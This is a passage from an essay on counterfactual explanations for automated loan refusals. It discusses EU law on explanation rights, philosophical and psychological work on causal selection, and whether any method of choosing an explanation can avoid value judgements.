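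Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so as written it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue in December 2026 that the right will have no practical effect for another year. The Future of Privacy Forum's account does not address this argument.

### What the law leaves to the lender

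These rules say much more about whether people get an explanation than about how a firm should choose one.

| Choice | What the GDPR, the CJEU ruling and Article 86 say |
|---|---|
| Which data the explanation reveals | People must be able to understand which of their data the firm used |
| Whether people can contest the decision | Yes, with human intervention, if the firm relies on contract or consent for a fully automated decision |
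| Which features a person may be asked to change | No rule |
| How much income equals a year of waiting | No rule |
| Whom the firm compares the person with | No rule |
| Which better outcome the explanation aims at | A different result, without saying which |
| How many alternatives the person sees | No number |
| Whether advice survives a new model | No rule |

Suppose the imaginary lender operates in the EU. It writes to a rejected applicant that it used their income, years in the job, debt and postcode, and that two more years in the job would have led to approval. This letter arguably satisfies the CJEU's ruling. It is better than a bare counterfactual because the applicant learns that their postcode played a part and can ask a human to review the decision. But they do not learn that the lender would have approved the same application with a different address.

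The Court's reference to variation in the data that the firm took into account could also mean each item of data, instead of one that the firm selects. On this more demanding reading, the lender would have to send all four statements, including the one about postcode. If the lender objected that four statements reveal its scoring rule, a court or data protection authority would have to decide how much the applicant may see.

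## Could a neutral method avoid the value judgements?

Once a lender has fixed its model, a counterfactual about the model's output is true or false regardless of anyone's values. A lender that dislikes the statement about the imaginary applicant's address and a campaigner who welcomes it will calculate the same score of 5. A defender of neutrality can therefore argue that values enter only when somebody selects one true statement from many, and that a method that selected without human judgement could keep them out.

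Long before machine learning, philosophers distinguished between whether an explanation is true and which causes it selects. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that people have no philosophical right to call one of them the cause and the rest mere conditions. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash that depended on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner. One person may call the tyre the cause, another the drunkenness, and a third the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis thinks all three can agree about the history of the crash and differ only over which part matters for their inquiry, which might be the "most remediable or blameworthy part".

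In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee call this an egalitarian concept of causation. Everything an event depends on is equally one of its causes, so the flow of electricity to a laptop caused an email to be sent just as much as the author's click did. By this standard, all four features of the applicant's file caused the refusal equally, and so did something outside the file, the lender's decision to penalise the postcode.

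### Causes as departures from the normal

Few people talk about causes in this egalitarian way. If a gardener neglects some plants and they die, people say that the gardener's failure to water them killed them. The Queen did not water them either, and they would have lived if she had, but nobody calls her failure a cause. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that people identify causes partly by judging what is normal. People say a spark caused a fire because the spark departs from the normal course of things, and they treat the oxygen as a background condition.

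The philosopher R. G. Collingwood emphasised control instead. In one sense of the word, a cause is something people can produce or prevent, so what counts as the cause depends on who is asking. When a car skids on a corner and overturns, the driver may blame the speed, the road surveyor the surface, and the manufacturer the car's design. In the loan case, the applicant has some control over their income and the lender has complete control over the penalty, but recourse methods cover only what the applicant controls.

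Psychologists found a similar pattern in how people imagine alternatives. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory holds that an abnormal event brings to mind alternatives that are more normal. In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, participants read about a Mr Jones, who was on his way home from work when a truck driver killed him. Some read that Jones had left early that day, and others that he had taken an unusual, scenic route. When they completed a sentence beginning "if only", the first group tended to imagine him leaving at his usual time, and the second tended to imagine him taking his usual route.

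In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) use such findings to explain why people select causes at all. A student who fails a test could truthfully say that she would have passed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. Only the last is worth her attention. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people tend to call something a cause when changing it would be a suitable way to get a different result. They also think people judge normality on a single scale that combines what usually happens with what ought to happen.

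On that scale, the refusal has at least two abnormal causes. The applicant's address is statistically unusual, because only 15% of applicants live in the penalised postcode. But someone who thinks lenders should not judge people by their neighbours will instead see the abnormality in the lender's rule of penalising that postcode.

### The professor and the pens

The best-known evidence that norms affect causal judgements comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). Participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them anyway. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message.

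Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for the same statement about the assistant, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. Both people did the same thing, and both groups usually did it, so the ratings probably differed because only the professor broke a rule.

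Participants may have been judging blame instead of causation, either because they confused the two or because, as the philosopher Julia Driver suggests, they thought it misleading to name the assistant when the question seemed to be about blame. The psychologist Mark Alicke proposes that disapproval biases people towards causal judgements that justify blaming someone.

Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, go further and suggest that when people say somebody caused something, they typically mean that the person was responsible for it. They gave 151 people versions of the story that varied how common it was for professors or assistants to take pens, which made no significant difference. They then gave 216 people versions that varied each character's own habits. People agreed more strongly that a character had caused the problem if he usually took pens. When Smith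 rarely took them and the assistant usually did, people rated Smith as less of a cause than the assistant, although only Smith had broken the rule. This is hard to explain if people pick the unusual event as the cause, but it makes sense if they are judging responsibility, since a habit of taking pens makes a shortage more likely.

However, blame cannot explain every case. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* describes experiments in which participants watched animated balls. One ball would go through a gate only if two others both got past barriers, and both did. Participants overwhelmingly said that it went through because of the ball that the barriers usually stopped. Since people don't blame balls, norms seem to affect causal judgements even without blame, though responsibility may explain much of the effect when the causes are people's actions.

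A loan refusal combines the two kinds of case, because income and debt are impersonal quantities that also reflect what somebody has done. If Sytsma and colleagues are right, an applicant who reads that debt caused the refusal may see a judgement about responsibility, even if the lender meant only to report how its model works. That would support the worry that advice can deflect responsibility, although these experiments were about pens, not refusal letters.

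### Choosing the question and finding the answer

Woodward accepts that people's interests influence which causes they select, but denies that this makes causal claims subjective. Different interests lead to different questions, and once a question is clear, the facts often determine its answer.

This works well for some questions about the loan. One is which single changes would get the applicant approved within a year without moving house, and the answer is a $20,000 raise or full repayment of the debt. Another is whether the lender would have approved the same file from another address, and the answer is yes. The lender and the applicant can check both answers, whatever they think about using postcodes in lending decisions.

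But an applicant usually asks something vaguer, such as "Why was I refused?" Lewis points out that a contrast can make such a question more precise. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because a university there invited him. His liking for good company and trains does not explain why he chose Melbourne, since it would have been a reason to visit any of these cities. Similarly, if the applicant asks why the lender approved a colleague instead, the answer is the postcode if the colleague differs only in address, or income if the colleague differs only in earning $70,000.

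Under Woodward's division between interests and facts, the choice of question is therefore still open to the charge of bias, although the answers are not. A neutral method would have to choose the question without favouring anyone's interests. Four methods might seem to do this: listing every counterfactual, using only statistics, using a true causal model, and letting the applicant choose.

### Listing every counterfactual

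A lender that reports every option still makes a choice that affects the list. Suppose it lists every set of changes that would get the applicant approved, leaving out any that include more change than necessary. Income can rise and debt can fall in steps of $1,000, and the applicant can wait up to two years and either move house or stay. The length of the list depends on how the lender records time in the job.

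| Unit for time in the job | Statements in the list | Statements that require no waiting | Statements that mention moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 232 | 22 | 1 |
| Whole years | 34 | 22 | 1 |

A complete list can hide information as effectively as a short letter. The applicant might have to read 231 statements about money and waiting before finding the one about the postcode. Lewis counts it as a defect when an explanation gives people more information than they can handle or presents it as a disorganised jumble.

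The lender therefore has to order the statements somehow. Sorting them by the size of the change requires a scale for comparing dollars with years. A random order needs no such scale, but the first statement would then require some waiting 91% of the time if the lender records months, and 35% of the time if it records years. A programmer may have chosen the unit without considering applicants. Lewis says more generally that there is "no one right way" to divide up a causal history, though some ways may be more natural than others.

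The list also covers only the features in the lender's model and, like any recourse program, leaves out changes to the model itself. These limits may be reasonable, but they come from a decision about what to explain.

### Using only statistics

A lender could instead let the data choose. The difficulties with scales and baselines would remain, since both depend on whose files are in the data. But the psychology of causal selection offers another candidate, a formula that Icard and colleagues proposed to predict which causes people pick. As Woodward presents it, the strength of a cause C is:

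strength = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

Necessity is the probability that the outcome would not have happened if someone had removed C. Sufficiency is the probability that adding C would have produced the outcome.

To apply this to the loan, we hold the applicant's time in the job and debt fixed. Income is either $50,000 or $70,000, and the postcode is either penalised or not. Only the combination of the lower income and the penalised postcode leads to a refusal, so each has a necessity of 1. The sufficiency of each is the probability that the other is present. Suppose 40% of applicants have the lower income, and income and postcode are unrelated.

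| Share of applicants in the penalised postcode | Strength of postcode | Strength of income |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.46 | 0.96 |

With 15%, for example, the strength of the postcode is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.91. The formula includes no judgement about postcodes, yet it ranks the penalty as less important when more people suffer from it. This may accurately describe how people think, as Woodward cites experiments in which participants did not count a factor as a cause if it was always present. But a lender that followed the formula would treat whatever is common as acceptable background, and an applicant can reasonably object.

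The formula can also pick a cause whose removal would not help. In the earlier example, the lender has separate rules on time in the job and debt, and the applicant fails both. Neither problem has any necessity, because removing it alone would not change the decision. Both have a sufficiency of 1, so the strength of each equals the proportion of applicants who have it. If 60% of applicants have too little time in their job and 30% have too much debt, the formula picks time in the job, even though waiting another year would not get this applicant a loan.

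The formula also doesn't always predict what people say. In the experiments that Woodward describes, when both balls failed to get past their barriers, the formula predicted that participants would choose the ball that was usually blocked, but they chose the two balls equally often.

Other statistical tools differ for similar reasons. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares three popular methods that approximate a complex model with a simple one. The methods give the most weight to different altered files when fitting the approximation, and none of these choices is better until we know what the explanation is for. The paper gives an example from image recognition. If a method compares a photograph with a plain grey image, grey pixels seem to have no effect. If it uses a blurred copy instead, colour seems irrelevant because blurring preserves it.

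### Using a true causal model

Estimated causal models can lead to bad advice, so suppose the lender has a perfect one, which correctly predicts the effects of every raise, repayment and change of job. The lender could then rule out recommendations that don't work, but would still have to rank the rest. Hitchcock and Knobe observe that a complete causal structure already determines what would have happened under any other conditions. People select causes from that structure because they also want to know which possibilities are worth considering, and they can't learn that from the structure alone.

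Even a question about the effect of one change can have two correct answers. Suppose, as before, that the applicant would put half of any raise towards their debts. A $10,000 raise then adds 1 point through income and 0.5 points through lower debt, for a total effect of 1.5 points. Woodward treats the total effect and the effect through income alone as answers to different causal questions. The total is more useful for deciding whether to ask for a raise, and the effect through income alone is more useful for checking how the lender treats income.

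Someone also has to choose the variables. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that no causal model captures absolutely objective relations in the world, because one thing can depend on another in one model but not in a different one. That conclusion is too strong if it means that a causal claim is never simply right or wrong, since whether an applicant would repay debt after a raise does not depend on which model we use. But the argument does show that accuracy alone does not identify a single model. One accurate model might include the applicant's actions but not the lender's scoring policy, while another might include both. Only the second could show that the lender could have prevented the refusal.

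### Letting the applicant choose

Somebody would have to decide which features an applicant can vary, in what steps, and which result appears first, even if the lender let applicants, who know what they want, explore the model themselves. These decisions would remain even if the practical difficulties, such as the time exploration takes and the risk of exposing the model, were solved.

Applicants can also choose only from possibilities they think of. In the experiment about Mr Jones, participants knew that he sometimes left early and sometimes took the scenic route, yet they tended to undo whichever was unusual that day. Someone who has always lived in the penalised postcode may likewise never think of testing another address. A lender could suggest it, but the lender would then be choosing a question for them. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer's own values can significantly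 affect what the recipient understands, and that a malicious explainer could discourage people from contesting a decision.

They recommend explanations that work more like a conversation, in which people can ask for reasons and dispute the answers. This is probably the best of the four approaches for an individual applicant, because it uses knowledge that no lender has. But it assumes that the applicant's interests should decide what the explanation is about. Many people would accept that when the purpose is advice. However, an applicant who cares only about getting a loan may never ask about the postcode, even though their neighbours have an interest in someone asking.

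### Simplicity and fairness

A designer might accept that selection involves values but say these values are only epistemic. Epistemic values, such as accuracy, simplicity and generality, are standards for good knowledge or understanding, while moral values concern what people owe one another. Scientists routinely prefer a simple theory without making a moral judgement. *Explanation Hacking* suggests that sparsity may also matter epistemically, because explanations with fewer features might apply to more cases.

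Whether sparsity is an epistemic or a moral criterion depends on how the counterfactual is used. Engineers who want to understand a model can prefer a one-feature counterfactual without taking a view about burdens. But if they send it to an applicant as advice, the same preference determines whether the applicant has to make one large change or two smaller ones.

Epistemic values can still rule out many explanations. Lewis notes that an explanation can fail because it is false, excludes too few possibilities, repeats what the recipient already knows, or addresses something they did not ask. These standards favour telling the imaginary applicant about the postcode, because most people already know that lenders care about income and debt, but few would guess that their address alone made the difference.

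That is a good argument for disclosure, and it doesn't depend on whether postcode penalties are unfair. But it can't settle how the lender should weigh informing the applicant against protecting its model. It also doesn't explain why the postcode penalty seems more important to disclose than an equally surprising rule, such as extra points for applying on a Tuesday. The penalty matters more because it may be unjust, which is a moral reason for wanting to know about it.

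### Better and worse judgements

Even if no method is neutral, some choices can be better than others, as Woodward argues about causal selection. People's selections follow regular patterns that often serve a purpose, and people can select badly by the standard of their own goals. Someone who wants to prevent fires will do better to control matches than oxygen, even though both are necessary.

Explanation methods can fail in the same way. If the aim is to help an applicant get a loan this year, advice to wait two years is a mistake. If the aim is to reveal grounds for a complaint, a method that never varies the postcode is a poor choice at this lender. Engineers with different moral views can agree on both points, because each concerns whether a method achieves a stated aim.

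The aims are also open to criticism. A method could efficiently choose the explanations that minimise complaints to a lender, but the lender could hardly defend that aim to the applicants whose complaints it prevents. It could defend the aim of helping people borrow at a rate they can afford, even to someone who would have ranked the options differently. A choice that can be justified to the people it affects still involves a value judgement, but the justification gives them a reason to accept it.

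The norms that guide selection need the same scrutiny. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people focus on broken norms because they want to avoid a bad result without making something else go wrong. This works for the pens if the rule about them is sensible. But if people see living in a poor neighbourhood, rather than the lender's penalty for it, as the abnormal part of a refusal, they will ask the applicant to move and leave the penalty in place. Anyone challenging that selection has to argue about the norm, because every counterfactual involved may be true.

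Such arguments probably won't settle some disagreements, including how many dollars a year of waiting is worth. But two engineers who disagree about the figure can still agree that valuing the year at zero is worse than using either of their figures.
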